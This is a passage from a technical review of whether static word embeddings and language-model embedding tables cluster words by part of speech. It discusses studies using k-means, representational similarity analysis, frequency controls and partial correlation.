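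Attaching part-of-speech tags to the words before training probably makes both the clustering and the classifier results look better than they should. Skip-gram learned the vector of "love_NOUN" only from uses that a tagger had already marked as nouns. Automatic taggers rely partly on neighbouring words, so each item's contexts had already been selected to fit its tag.

The cross-validation has a different problem. Kutuzov and colleagues repeated each vector in proportion to the word's frequency, so that function words, which are few but frequent, would carry enough weight. This turned 10,000 vectors into 177,343 training examples. The paper does not say whether all copies of a word stayed in the same tenth of the data. If they did not, the classifier was often tested on vectors it had been trained on. The 0.91 for rarer words is more trustworthy because those words were not in the training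 set, although their vectors also came from tagged text.

#### Vectors from untagged text

Kutuzov and colleagues also trained skip-gram on the same lemmas without tags. They then trained a classifier to predict part of speech from the vectors, using 1,564 lemmas that annotators of an English treebank had always or mostly given the same tag. Its accuracy was 0.938 in cross-validation and 0.84 on about 20,900 word occurrences in the treebank's test text. The classifier had to give each lemma the same tag everywhere, so some errors on test words with several parts of speech were unavoidable.

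These results are better evidence about ordinary word2vec vectors, but the training and test data still overlap. The researchers again repeated words according to their frequency before cross-validation, and common lemmas such as "the" must appear in both the training words and the test text. The 0.84 therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new words.

A classifier that copies the tags of the nearest vectors did almost as well, scoring 0.913 and 0.81. This suggests that a word's closest neighbours usually share its part of speech, even though k-means does not recover the classes. But overlap especially helps this kind of classifier, because a repeated word's nearest vector is its own copy.

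#### How many dimensions?

No single dimension of the vectors identifies part of speech. With the tagged vectors, a classifier using only the best dimension had an F-score of 0.22. In the untagged experiment, Kutuzov and colleagues ranked the dimensions by how strongly they were related to part of speech and added them one group at a time. Accuracy was 0.51 with the best three dimensions and began to level off at around 100 dimensions.

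This doesn't mean that parts of speech need a hundred independent directions, because one useful direction can be spread over all 300 entries of a vector. Skip-gram depends only on dot products, which stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together, so its axes are arbitrary. In *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech*, Milička, Kraus and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict parts of speech from word2vec vectors in French, Czech, Finnish, Russian and English. The network still classified words reasonably well when all the information had to pass through a layer of three units, so a few directions can be enough. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that each part of speech partly has its own directions in skip-gram vectors trained on tagged text.

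Milička and colleagues kept all forms of a lemma on the same side of the split between training and test words, so the network could not classify "walked" correctly just because it had been trained on "walks". Nouns, verbs and adjectives occupied distinct regions in all five languages but overlapped at their borders. The English regions were the closest together, largely because so many English words, such as "laugh" and "care", are both nouns and verbs. Since the network learned its three dimensions from the tags, the plots show that the classes are separable but not that clustering would find them.

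#### The misclassified words

The classifier for tagged vectors misclassified 1,741 of the roughly 17,000 rarer words. Almost 30% of the errors were between common and proper nouns, and another 30% were between nouns and adjectives. For example, the corpus tags "starboard" and "hypertext" as nouns, but they often stand before another noun as an adjective would. The 57 verbs that the classifier labeled as adjectives were mainly ones that appear as passive participles, such as "intertwine" and "disillusion".

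In some cases the classifier's label was arguably better than the corpus's. Of the 55 nouns it labelled as numerals, about 90% were amounts such as "£70" and "33%". It also labelled "plain", "clear" and "sharp" as adjectives where the corpus had adverbs, and Kutuzov and colleagues concluded that the corpus was wrong about phrases like "makes it plain that". To score perfectly, the classifier would have had to match the corpus's conventions and mistakes.

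### Gaussian clusters and the order of tags

Lin, Ammar and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised POS Induction with Word Embeddings*, tried to recover parts of speech without training a classifier on any tags. They combined word2vec vectors with a hidden Markov model, which treats a sentence as a chain of unseen tags. Each tag depends on the one before it, and each word depends on its own tag:

p(words, tags) = Πᵢ p(tagᵢ | tagᵢ₋₁) × p(wordᵢ | tagᵢ)

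In the classic version, every tag has a list of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary, and the model doesn't take into account that "dog" resembles "cat". Lin and colleagues replaced the list with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around a centre μ in the embedding space. A tag is most likely to produce words near its centre, and the probability density for a word with vector v is proportional to

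exp(−|v − μ|² / 0.9)

The 0.9 is twice the variance, which they fixed at 0.45 because estimating it from the data made the results much worse.

Training resembles k-means. The program estimates how likely each tag is for each occurrence of a word, then moves each tag's centre to the average of the word vectors, weighted by those probabilities. But the estimates also depend on the neighbouring tags, so the same word can receive different tags in different sentences.

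Lin and colleagues tested the approach on Arabic, Basque, Danish, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Turkish and Zulu. On average, the Gaussian model beat older systems that relied on hand-designed features, such as a word's ending. Lin and colleagues' best system combined such features with the embeddings. *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction* (Stratos, 2018) lists an average V-measure of 0.50 for that system across all the languages except Zulu. A classic hidden Markov model without embeddings averaged 0.11. The gain doesn't come from the vectors' geometry alone, since the embeddings were trained on much more text than the older systems used. The order of the tags also helps, so the scores are weaker evidence about static vectors than a plain k-means test would be.

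Lin and colleagues' comparison of window sizes is more direct evidence, because only the embeddings changed. They trained skip-gram with windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 words, and the window of 1 gave the best average. A version of skip-gram that tracks each neighbour's position did moderately better, and its advantage grew with the window, but it also worked best with a window of 1. Both results fit the argument that immediate neighbours, and the side they are on, provide most of the evidence about grammar. Varying the number of dimensions between 20 and 200 made no consistent difference.

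In a further experiment on English, Lin and colleagues started each centre at the average of ten random words from one part of speech, then trained the model as before. The words nearest to the centres generally had the right part of speech, but they were not typical examples. The five closest to the verb centre were "entails", "aspires", "attaches", "foresees" and "deems", whereas linguists usually consider physical actions in the past tense to be the most typical verbs. Lin and colleagues suggest that these abstract verbs are central because they are rarely used as other parts of speech, while "bite" is often a noun. All five are also third-person forms ending in *-s*, so the centre may reflect that form more than verbs in general.

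### Later results

Researchers call this task part-of-speech induction. The most common test uses the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, with 45 tags and many-to-one accuracy as the score. Stratos used it to test k-means on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which are static embeddings learned from co-occurrence counts. He compared this with his own network, which learns to label words so that each label is predictable from the two words on either side. *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (Gupta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) clusters contextual representations from multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (2022) combines a language model with hand-designed features.

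| Method | Many-to-one accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on GloVe vectors | 32.6 | Stratos |
| Brown clustering | 65.6 | Stratos |
| K-means on contextual representations | 72.4 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Network that predicts labels from neighbours | 78.1 | Stratos |
| Deep clustering of contextual representations, with spelling | 79.5 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Language model with hand-designed features | 83.2 | *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features* |
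| Taggers trained on labelled text | over 97.5 | *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features* |

Differences of a point or two mean little. Stratos used this treebank's tags to choose his settings, and Zhou, Zhang and Bansal (2022) note in *Masked Part-Of-Speech Model* that earlier papers often chose their final model in different ways or did not say how.

The 32.6 for k-means on GloVe is far below the other scores. Stratos uses the nearest neighbours of "made" to illustrate the problem. The closest are "making" and "make", but the top ten also include "that", "they", "but" and "even". The 0.52 from Kutuzov and colleagues is on a different scale, but they used lemmas, attached tags, a window of two words and 16 coarse classes, all of which should help. K-means on ordinary vectors with a fine tagset may recover much less.

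Words with several parts of speech explain only a little of the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a method that gives each word a single tag could reach 94.6% on this treebank. Stratos's network also gives each word one label but scores about 16 points lower, so most of its errors come from failing to find the right classes.

Cardenas and colleagues obtained a similar ranking in other languages. They compared Brown clustering, a method from 1992, with k-means on fastText vectors, which resemble word2vec vectors but also use the letters in a word. With 500 clusters each, Brown clustering recovered parts of speech better in English, German, French, Russian, Persian and Swahili, by margins from 9 points in Russian to 22 in Swahili. This is probably because Brown clustering uses only adjacent words, while k-means is also affected by the differences in topic and meaning that the embeddings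 contain.

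## Do the embedding tables of large language models group words by part of speech?

In the embedding tables of large language models, words of the same part of speech are closer together on average than words of different parts of speech. K-means also finds some clusters that contain only verbs or only adjectives. Papadimitriou and Prince tested this grouping most directly, using representational similarity analysis on Pythia and OLMo.

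### Representational similarity analysis

The method, which comes from neuroscience, measures whether two sets of distances between the same items agree. With word vectors and parts of speech, it has three steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the vectors of every pair of words.
2. Give every pair a second distance, which is 0 if the two words have the same part of speech and 1 if they don't.
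3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The invented counts for "dog", "cat", "run" and "sleep" from earlier can serve as vectors, with one minus the cosine as the distance between two words. The table gives this distance for all six pairs, first using only the four grammatical contexts, then adding the two topical contexts, "park" and "bed".

| Pair | Distance, grammatical contexts | Distance, with topical contexts | Part-of-speech distance |
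|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.001 | 0.46 | 0 |
| run, sleep | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0 |
| dog, run | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1 |
| cat, sleep | 0.81 | 0.29 | 1 |
| dog, sleep | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| cat, run | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1 |

Write d for a pair's vector distance, p for its part-of-speech distance, and d̄ and p̄ for their averages over the six pairs. The correlation is

r = Σ (d − d̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (d − d̄)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

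The correlation r is 0.998 for the grammatical contexts. Adding the topical contexts lowers it to 0.114 / √(0.235 × 1.333), or about 0.20. The counts that distinguish nouns from verbs are the same in both cases, but the topical contexts add differences unrelated to part of speech, which reduce the correlation.

The correlation can therefore be low even when the classes are perfectly separable. For the 200 invented medical and cooking words, r is only 0.05, although a classifier can separate the nouns from the verbs without error. A correlation of 1 would require all pairs from the same class to be the same distance apart, and all pairs from different classes to be some single greater distance apart. "Dog" would then be no closer to "cat" than to "justice". For much the same reason, Papadimitriou and Prince don't interpret their correlations as absolute strengths.

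Class sizes also affect the result. If a test uses 600 nouns, 200 verbs and 200 adjectives, noun pairs make up 82% of all the pairs that share a part of speech. The correlation then depends mostly on how close the nouns are to each other, and it could be high even if the adjectives are poorly grouped.

One advantage of the method is that it compares distances within each table, not the entries of one table with those of another. It therefore works even when two tables have completely different axes, as the input and output tables of one model usually do.

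### Part of speech in Pythia and OLMo

Papadimitriou and Prince analysed 339 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They ranked the entries within each embedding and defined the distance between two embeddings as one minus the correlation between their ranks. When they repeated their tests of meaning with cosine and straight-line distance, the results were almost identical.

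They compared these distances with three grammatical classifications: part of speech, grammatical tags from the online dictionary Wiktionary, and the verb classes of VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by meaning and by the sentence patterns they allow. As a baseline, they sorted words into random groups. Distances based on these groups should have a correlation near 0 with those in any embedding table.

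Both models' tables quickly came to correlate with the grammatical classifications, but less strongly than with measures of meaning. Of these classifications, a combination of part of speech and Wiktionary tags correlated most strongly with the tables. This suggests that the tables group words more finely than by part of speech alone, much as the Penn tagset divides verbs by form.

The results for meaning are also relevant to part of speech. Papadimitriou and Prince used a standard list of word pairs that separates similarity from relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but refer to very different things. The correlations for similarity and relatedness were 0.56 and 0.21 in Pythia's final table, and 0.59 and 0.50 for GloVe vectors.

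Similar words can often replace each other in a sentence, while related words mainly share a topic. Pythia's table therefore seems to reflect substitution more and topic less than GloVe's vectors do. K-means recovers parts of speech poorly from GloVe partly because of differences in topic, so it might do better on Pythia's table. This evidence is only indirect, because "car", "truck" and "road" are all nouns, and a table could score well on pairs of such words without separating nouns from verbs.

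### How the grouping develops during training

In Pythia, the correlation with part of speech peaked about 15% of the way through training (roughly 20,000 of 143,000 steps) and then settled at a lower level. The correlations with Wiktionary tags and VerbNet classes did the same, while the correlation with the combined tags rose more steadily. In OLMo, the correlation with part of speech rose sharply until about the same point and reached a similar value, but then kept rising. Papadimitriou and Prince leave open why the two models differ.

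The correlation in Pythia could have declined without the table losing information about part of speech. In the four-word example, adding topical counts lowered the correlation from 0.998 to 0.20 without changing any of the grammatical counts. Pythia's embeddings kept changing a good deal after 20,000 steps, and new information of other kinds could have lowered the correlation in the same way.

Papadimitriou and Prince looked for the word pairs whose distances changed most between step 20,000 and step 142,000. The pairs that moved closest together were nearly all rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" or "vertex" and "vertices". Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that this is a side effect of learning what the words mean, since a noun and its plural mean almost the same thing. These changes pull some nouns together but don't move nouns as a whole away from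 verbs. The Penn tagset also tags singular and plural nouns separately, so the changes bring together words from different classes.

#### Frequency

Papadimitriou and Prince also compared the distances between word embeddings with the differences between the words' frequency ranks (the most frequent word and the third most frequent are 2 apart). The correlation rose steadily throughout training. When they used raw counts instead of ranks, the correlation went up and down. Rank is probably the more sensible measure, because raw counts put enormous distances between the few most common words. The first and third differ by 2.3 billion occurrences in the web text they counted.

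Frequency complicates the results for part of speech because function words are also the most frequent words. If embeddings of words with similar frequency move together, "the" and "of" will end up near each other even if grammar plays no role. Papadimitriou and Prince found that function words settled into their final arrangement earlier than content words, and that the 100 most frequent words settled earlier than the rest. They say they cannot tell whether frequency or grammatical function causes these effects, and they call the failure to separate frequency from other factors a key limitation. Separating the two requires further controls, such as comparing equally frequent words.

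#### Traces of the random start

Before training, a model's embeddings are random. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100 and correlated the distances between each group's embeddings before training with those at the end. Only the most frequent group had a correlation of 0. The less frequent groups kept some of their random arrangement, and the correlation for content words as a whole was above 0.1. OLMo showed the same pattern.

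Distances set by random initialization could survive long training because rare words occur so seldom. Each occurrence of a rare word changes its embedding more than an occurrence of a frequent word does, but there are far fewer occurrences. Lopardo and colleagues found that an input table stays close to its random starting values for thousands of steps, which also suggests that these distances could persist.

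Random vectors contain no information about part of speech, so whatever remains of them blurs the grouping. This blurring is presumably stronger outside the 1,000 most common words, where most of the vocabulary lies, so results from common words may overstate how well a whole table groups by part of speech.

#### The output table

Papadimitriou and Prince also tested the output tables and found similar correlations with the linguistic measures. But distances in the input and output tables correlated only weakly with each other, so both tables can partly reflect part of speech while differing in most other respects. The two tables agreed most about 15% of the way through training, when the grammatical correlations also peaked, and they agreed much more on frequent words than on rare ones.

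He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the output tables of smaller Pythia models over training and found word categories much earlier. They took 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database of English words. For each category, they trained a classifier to distinguish its members from all other whole-word tokens, using only the rows of the output table. Their score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the accuracies on members and non-members, so guessing gives 0.5.

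In Pythia-160M, the median score across categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. By step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, all 35 categories had risen clearly above their starting scores and stayed there. For 33 of them, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the median category made the same lasting rise at step 512. Frequency, word length and similar properties predicted some categories well early on, but from step 512 the embeddings had a higher median score than these properties did.

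These dates are compatible with the peak at 15%, since a classifier can pick out a category that has little effect on most distances. The models, tables and categories also differ. WordNet's categories are narrower than parts of speech, so a classifier that picks out animal nouns doesn't show that nouns as a whole are separable.

*Context Staircase* (Yao, 2026) offers a possible reason for the early organisation. Early in training, embeddings reflect the simplest statistics, which link a token to the token the model has to predict and ignore the rest of the context. Later, they reflect statistics that involve more and more surrounding tokens. Yao derives this order mathematically for models initialised with small random values. Brown clustering recovers word classes from adjacent pairs alone, so a table that has learned only the simplest statistics could already show some grouping by part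 of speech. The later statistics would then add other distinctions, which fits the peak and decline in Pythia but doesn't explain why OLMo's correlation kept rising.

The training step at which word categories appear also depends on how the model is set up. When He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in how fast the output table learned, the fastest-learning table developed its structure earliest, though the models' final losses were nearly the same. The step therefore does not by itself show how hard the categories are to learn.

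Papadimitriou and Prince propose studying whether changes in the layout of the vocabulary help models gain particular abilities. The early organisation of the vocabulary makes this plausible, but He and colleagues found that grammatical information can also appear early in the layers. They gave Pythia-6.9B sentence beginnings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next verb has to be "are" and not "is". By step 512, a classifier trained on the model's final vectors could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own predictions were still at chance. The contextual representations contained the subject's number before the model could use the output table to choose the right verb, so grammatical information doesn't have to start in the table and spread to the layers.

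### Clusters in the tables

Representational similarity analysis measures average closeness, so it can't show which words form groups. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) reports a cluster analysis of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words. Grindrod and Grindrod used k-means to sort the model's 50,265 static embeddings into 200 clusters, then read through the clusters to see what their members had in common.

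They set aside 74 clusters. In 59 of these, every token was a symbol or a piece of a word, and most of the other 15 were very small and devoted to a single word or word part. Of the remaining 126 clusters, some contained only adjectives, only verbs or only adverbs. Others contained only capitalised words, or only words with the same ending, such as *-ing* or *-ed*.

The two clusters cited as containing only adverbs are also the two cited for the ending *-ly*, so the grouping could reflect the grammar of adverbs or something else that words in *-ly* have in common. RoBERTa has no access to the letters in a token, so any similarity between whole-word tokens with the same ending has to come from how the words are used. But many adverbs, such as "soon" and "often", don't end in *-ly*, so a cluster of *-ly* words covers only part of the class.

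Grindrod and Grindrod list 67 clusters as the clearest examples of grouping by meaning and print the five tokens nearest to each centre. Some of these clusters mix parts of speech:

| Description | Five tokens nearest the centre |
|---|---|
| Humour | laughed, humorous, hilarious, laugh, amusing |
| Writing | writing, email, write, wrote, emails |
| Food | foods, food, delicious, beer, snacks |
| Body parts | legs, knee, neck, thigh, muscles |
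| Negative terms | horrible, bizarre, ridiculous, disgusting, terrible |
| Past tense negative terms | destroyed, arrested, attacked, defeated, detained |
| Comparative adjectives | smaller, bigger, better, stronger, larger |

In more than half of the 67 clusters, though, the five tokens share a part of speech. Meaning alone can produce this, because words for body parts are all nouns. Grammar can also produce a cluster whose words are related in meaning. The comparative adjectives form a grammatical class with its own Penn tag, and their shared meaning follows from their form. The cluster containing "destroyed", "arrested" and "attacked" fits the ending *-ed*, a verb form and a kind of meaning equally well.

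Reading through the clusters also doesn't show whether they are more uniform than chance would produce. If most whole words in a vocabulary are nouns, many clusters will consist mainly of nouns even if the algorithm ignores grammar. The large number of clusters makes uniform ones easier to find, as it did with word2vec. A cluster that contains only adjectives may still hold a small fraction of the adjectives in the table.

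Grindrod and Grindrod did compare their clusters with chance for meaning. They took published ratings of English words for five properties, including how pleasant a word is and how concrete. For each cluster, they calculated how likely its ratings would be if its words were a random sample of all the rated words, and compared the result with 100,000 random samples of the same size. In the cluster with "horrible" and "bizarre", for instance, 79% of the 340 rated words scored below 4 for pleasantness, against 18% of all rated words. They found that 27 clusters had improbable ratings for pleasantness and 60 for concreteness.

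They argue that grammar or word form alone couldn't plausibly produce such results. This is convincing for pleasantness, since "horrible" and "wonderful" are both adjectives, but less so for concreteness, which depends partly on part of speech. A cluster of adverbs will contain few words for things one can touch, whatever else its members have in common. Running the same test with part-of-speech tags in place of ratings would show which clusters contain more verbs or adjectives than expected by chance.

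#### Clusters in an output table

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. They wanted to know whether experts specialise in particular kinds of vocabulary. To avoid choosing the kinds themselves, they ran k-means on the output table of one such model, OLMoE-1B-7B, with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters.

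With 10 clusters, one contained mainly word stems such as "analys", "synth" and "determ", along with whole verbs such as "walked" and "argued". With 50 clusters, one consisted of three-digit numbers, and with 100, one consisted of fragments in capital letters, such as "ER" and "CON". Larger numbers of clusters produced narrower topics. One of the 1,000 clusters contained "economic", "capitalism" and "recession", and one of the 5,000 contained "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

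Herbst and colleagues describe most clusters as either syntactic or semantic groups of related tokens. None of the nine examples they print corresponds to a part of speech such as noun or verb. In some, all the printed tokens are nouns, but they also have closely related meanings, such as "ghost", "devil", "wizard", "vampire" and "witch". The broadest divisions in this embedding table may reflect the type of token more than grammar, since a cluster of stems appears even when k-means divides the whole vocabulary into only ten groups. Nine examples are too few to be sure.

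Elsewhere, the study tests 16 parts of speech, but with classifiers trained on the experts' neurons. Those neurons process tokens in context, so the results don't apply to static embeddings.

#### The missing score

None of these studies gives a score for how well clusters in a language model's embedding table match parts of speech. It is therefore unknown whether the tables of recent models would do better or worse than tagged word2vec vectors, for which Kutuzov and colleagues found an adjusted Rand index of 0.52. They might do better because topic has a weaker effect in Pythia, but the word pieces and the leftovers of random initialisation could make the match worse.

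Measuring whether tokens group by part of speech would take some preparation, because the vectors in a table can all share a large common component. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 0.96. He and colleagues found such a component in the output tables of Pythia and OLMo-2, where it generally raised the cosines between tokens. They removed it by subtracting the average row from every row. This subtraction can change the results of a method that uses cosines quite a bit, but it doesn't change the clusters from k-means with straight-line distances, because moving all the vectors by the same amount preserves the distances between them.

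Duplicate tokens are another difficulty, because most vocabularies have separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured how much such variants affect the input embedding tables of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Hu linked two tokens if their cosine similarity exceeded a cutoff, set for each model near the point where the average token has one link.

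Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitals or surrounding spaces. Excluding the largest connected group in each table, 34% to 45% of the groups consisted entirely of such variants. At least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contained no letters or digits, and most were combinations of brackets, semicolons or quotation marks with line breaks. Hu leaves open what the remaining groups have in common. The six models have only about four different tables among them, because two inherited nearly all their embeddings from the same source as another model in the set.

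Counting "dog" and "Dog" as two nouns that happen to be close together makes the grouping by part of speech look stronger than it is. Grindrod and Grindrod avoided this in their tests of meaning by rating only one variant of each word. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split between training and test data, their final median score fell only from 0.874 to 0.841, so duplicates accounted for little of that result. A clustering score could be more sensitive to duplicates, because k-means works directly on distances and a token's nearest neighbours are often its variants.

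## How much of the grouping comes from word frequency and spelling?

Function words are so frequent that grouping vectors by word frequency alone would also appear to group them partly by part of speech. Wilson and Schakel's *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) counted word frequencies in 482 million words of Wikipedia text. "The" made up about one word in 13. Only 36 words occurred more than about a million times, and all the examples printed from this group, such as "of", "was" and "but", are function words. Nearly a million other strings, such as "zhangzhongzhu" and "yewell", occurred only once or twice.

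Spelling may also explain some of the grouping. Many adverbs end in *-ly* and many verb forms end in *-ing* or *-ed*, so adverbs, for example, may cluster because they look alike.

### Frequency in word2vec-type vectors

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) sorted words by frequency and compared the cosines of random pairs in skip-gram, GloVe and fastText vectors. Pairs of very frequent words had the highest average cosine in all three. In GloVe, words of similar frequency were fairly close at every frequency level, and words of very different frequency were far apart. "The" and "of" may therefore be neighbours because both are common, but they may also occur in similar contexts.

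Wilson and Schakel separated these explanations by editing the text before training word2vec on it. They took words such as "squad" and replaced each occurrence with one of a series of invented words, using the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. The invented words all had the same contexts and differed only in frequency. As frequency increased, the vectors gradually changed direction and grew longer, so contexts alone did not determine them. To make the effect easier to see, they had turned off subsampling, a common step that skips many occurrences of very frequent words. Standard vectors may show the effect less strongly.

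Vector length also depends on how varied a word's contexts are. When Wilson and Schakel scattered a word at random through the text, its vector became shorter. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) found both effects in the names of the months. The more frequent names had longer vectors, except for "may", which was by far the most frequent but had the shortest vector, presumably because it is also a verb. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) showed that the squared length of a skip-gram vector reflects how much a word's contexts differ from the text as a whole. Function words are frequent but occur almost everywhere, so their frequency makes their vectors longer while their varied contexts make them shorter.

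Vector length affects k-means with Euclidean distance, but not cosine similarity. Scaling all vectors to the same length before clustering removes this effect, but word frequency still affects their direction.

#### Leading principal components

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction in which they vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, plotted words along the first two components of word2vec-type vectors and found that word frequency changed visibly across the plots, though they give no correlation. They also found that all the vectors share a large common part. In five sets of English vectors, the average vector was between 25% and 54% as long as a typical one.

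They proposed removing both:

1. Subtract the average vector μ from every word's vector v.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the results.
3. Remove what each vector has in common with the first D components, where D is about a hundredth of the number of dimensions (three for 300-dimensional vectors).

The new vector is

v′ = (v − μ) − Σᵢ₌₁ᴰ (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ

One of their tests clustered concepts such as "bear" and "city" into categories. With word2vec vectors, the share of concepts in the right group rose from 72% to 82% on one dataset and from 54% to 58% on another. With GloVe vectors, the share rose on only one of three datasets, by about a percentage point. The other tests covered word similarity, analogies, sentence similarity and text classification, but not clustering by part of speech.

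*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that these components are removed because frequency arguably has nothing to do with a word's meaning. That reasoning doesn't apply to part of speech, because function words and content words differ in frequency. Removing the components may therefore also remove a real grammatical difference.

#### Rare words stay near the start

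*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) studied word2vec vectors trained on news and the embeddings of a translation model. It called the most frequent 20% of words popular and the rest rare. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, but randomly chosen neighbours would have reached about 80%, because 80% of all words were rare by definition. The neighbours themselves are better evidence of a problem. In the word2vec vectors, the neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away.

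Gong and colleagues suggest that this happens because training updates rare words less often. All vectors start near the origin, and those of popular words moved about twice as far on average as those of rare words. To counteract this, Gong and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish popular words from rare ones by their embeddings, while adjusting the embeddings to make it fail. The new embeddings did better in tests of word similarity, language modelling, translation and text classification.

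Comparing such embeddings with ordinary ones would help show how much frequency contributes to grouping by part of speech. The test would be incomplete, because the popular fifth of the vocabulary contains practically all function words along with many nouns and verbs, and this training does not remove differences in frequency within that fifth.

### Frequency in language models' tables

In the output tables of language models, frequency has a clear function. When the preceding text gives few clues, a model can do little better than predict each token according to its overall frequency. This is easy if the output table contains a direction d that gives frequent tokens high scores:

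uᵢ · d ≈ log(frequency of token i) + constant

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, fitted such a direction to the output tables of 14 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, using the most frequent 70% of each vocabulary. It explained 75% to 92% of the variation in log frequency. In Pythia, the direction appeared early in training. Liu and colleagues also found a visible frequency gradient in the first two principal components of every model they plotted, so the pattern Mu and Viswanath saw in word2vec-type vectors also appears in large output tables.

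They argue that this direction is useful, not a defect. When context was scarce or scrambled, the models' final vectors pointed more strongly along it. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about outlier dimensions, the few dimensions in which a model's vectors have extreme values. Disabling them in Pythia-12B made the model predict frequent tokens less often and rare tokens more often.

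*LLaCO* (2026) measured the average cosine between tokens in eight recent input tables, including those of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and got only 0.016 to 0.030. If we scale all the vectors to length 1, their average has a length of only about 0.13 to 0.17, so these tables lack the large common part of word2vec-type vectors. They could still contain a frequency gradient, because if common tokens lie at one end of a direction and rare tokens at the other, the two ends largely cancel in the average. Distances in Pythia's input table increasingly reflected frequency rank during training.

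The relationship between vector length and token frequency also varies across models and tables, so lengths need to be checked before a table is clustered. In OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, Lopardo and colleagues found that nearly all vectors in the separate input table had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, whatever the token's frequency. In the output table and the shared table, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's entries. Greater variance generally means a longer vector, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors there, the opposite of word2vec. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) found no trend in a diffusion language model, a type that fills in masked tokens over several rounds.

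Frequency also affects how much the vectors change during training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked input embeddings after the early phase of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens varied less between checkpoints, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and variation. The correlation was weak or absent in EuroBERT, partly, Bernas and colleagues suggest, because its developers balanced the languages in its training text.

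### Controlling for frequency

The simplest control is a classifier given only a word's log frequency. If it labels 60% of the words correctly and a classifier trained on embeddings labels 90% correctly, frequency alone can't explain the difference. The frequency-only classifier would probably separate function words from content words well and nouns from verbs badly. He et al. used this kind of baseline on Pythia's output table, but for much narrower categories than parts of speech.

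Another control is to compare words of similar frequency. *Where New Words Are Born* (2020) paired each recently coined word with an established word of similar frequency and length before comparing their positions in an embedding space. *Quantifying Cognitive Factors in Lexical Decline* (2021) also matched part of speech. To test grouping by part of speech, we would instead pair each noun with a verb of about the same frequency, so that frequency couldn't help tell them apart.

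This doesn't work for the most common function words because no content words are as frequent. In Wilson and Schakel's counts, "music" and "life" occurred between 260,000 and 530,000 times, while "of" occurred more than 16 million times. A study could include rarer function words such as "amid" and "whereas", but the results may not apply to "of".

A third option is to remove the leading components, or the frequency direction that Liu and colleagues fitted, and measure the grouping again. If the score hardly changes, the grouping doesn't depend on those directions. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the directions may have encoded both frequency and part of speech. Removing the fitted direction is more precise, since leading components can also reflect topic or type of token.

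The result may also depend on how the researcher averages the vectors. In a plain average, a word that occurs twice counts as much as "the". *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights words by frequency when it centres and rescales the vectors. On a sentence-similarity test, this raised the score of one set of vectors from 52.2 to 66.9.

#### Partial correlation

Representational similarity analysis allows a more direct control, because frequency can supply a third list of distances, such as the difference in log frequency between two words. Suppose that across all pairs of words in an invented study

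- embedding distance correlates 0.30 with part-of-speech distance,
- embedding distance correlates 0.40 with frequency distance, and
- part-of-speech distance correlates 0.50 with frequency distance.

The partial correlation measures how strongly embedding distance and part-of-speech distance are related once we have subtracted from each what a straight-line fit on frequency distance predicts. With e for embedding, p for part of speech and f for frequency, it is

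r(e, p | f) = (r(e, p) − r(e, f) × r(p, f)) / √((1 − r(e, f)²) × (1 − r(p, f)²))

= (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50) / √(0.84 × 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.794 ≈ 0.13

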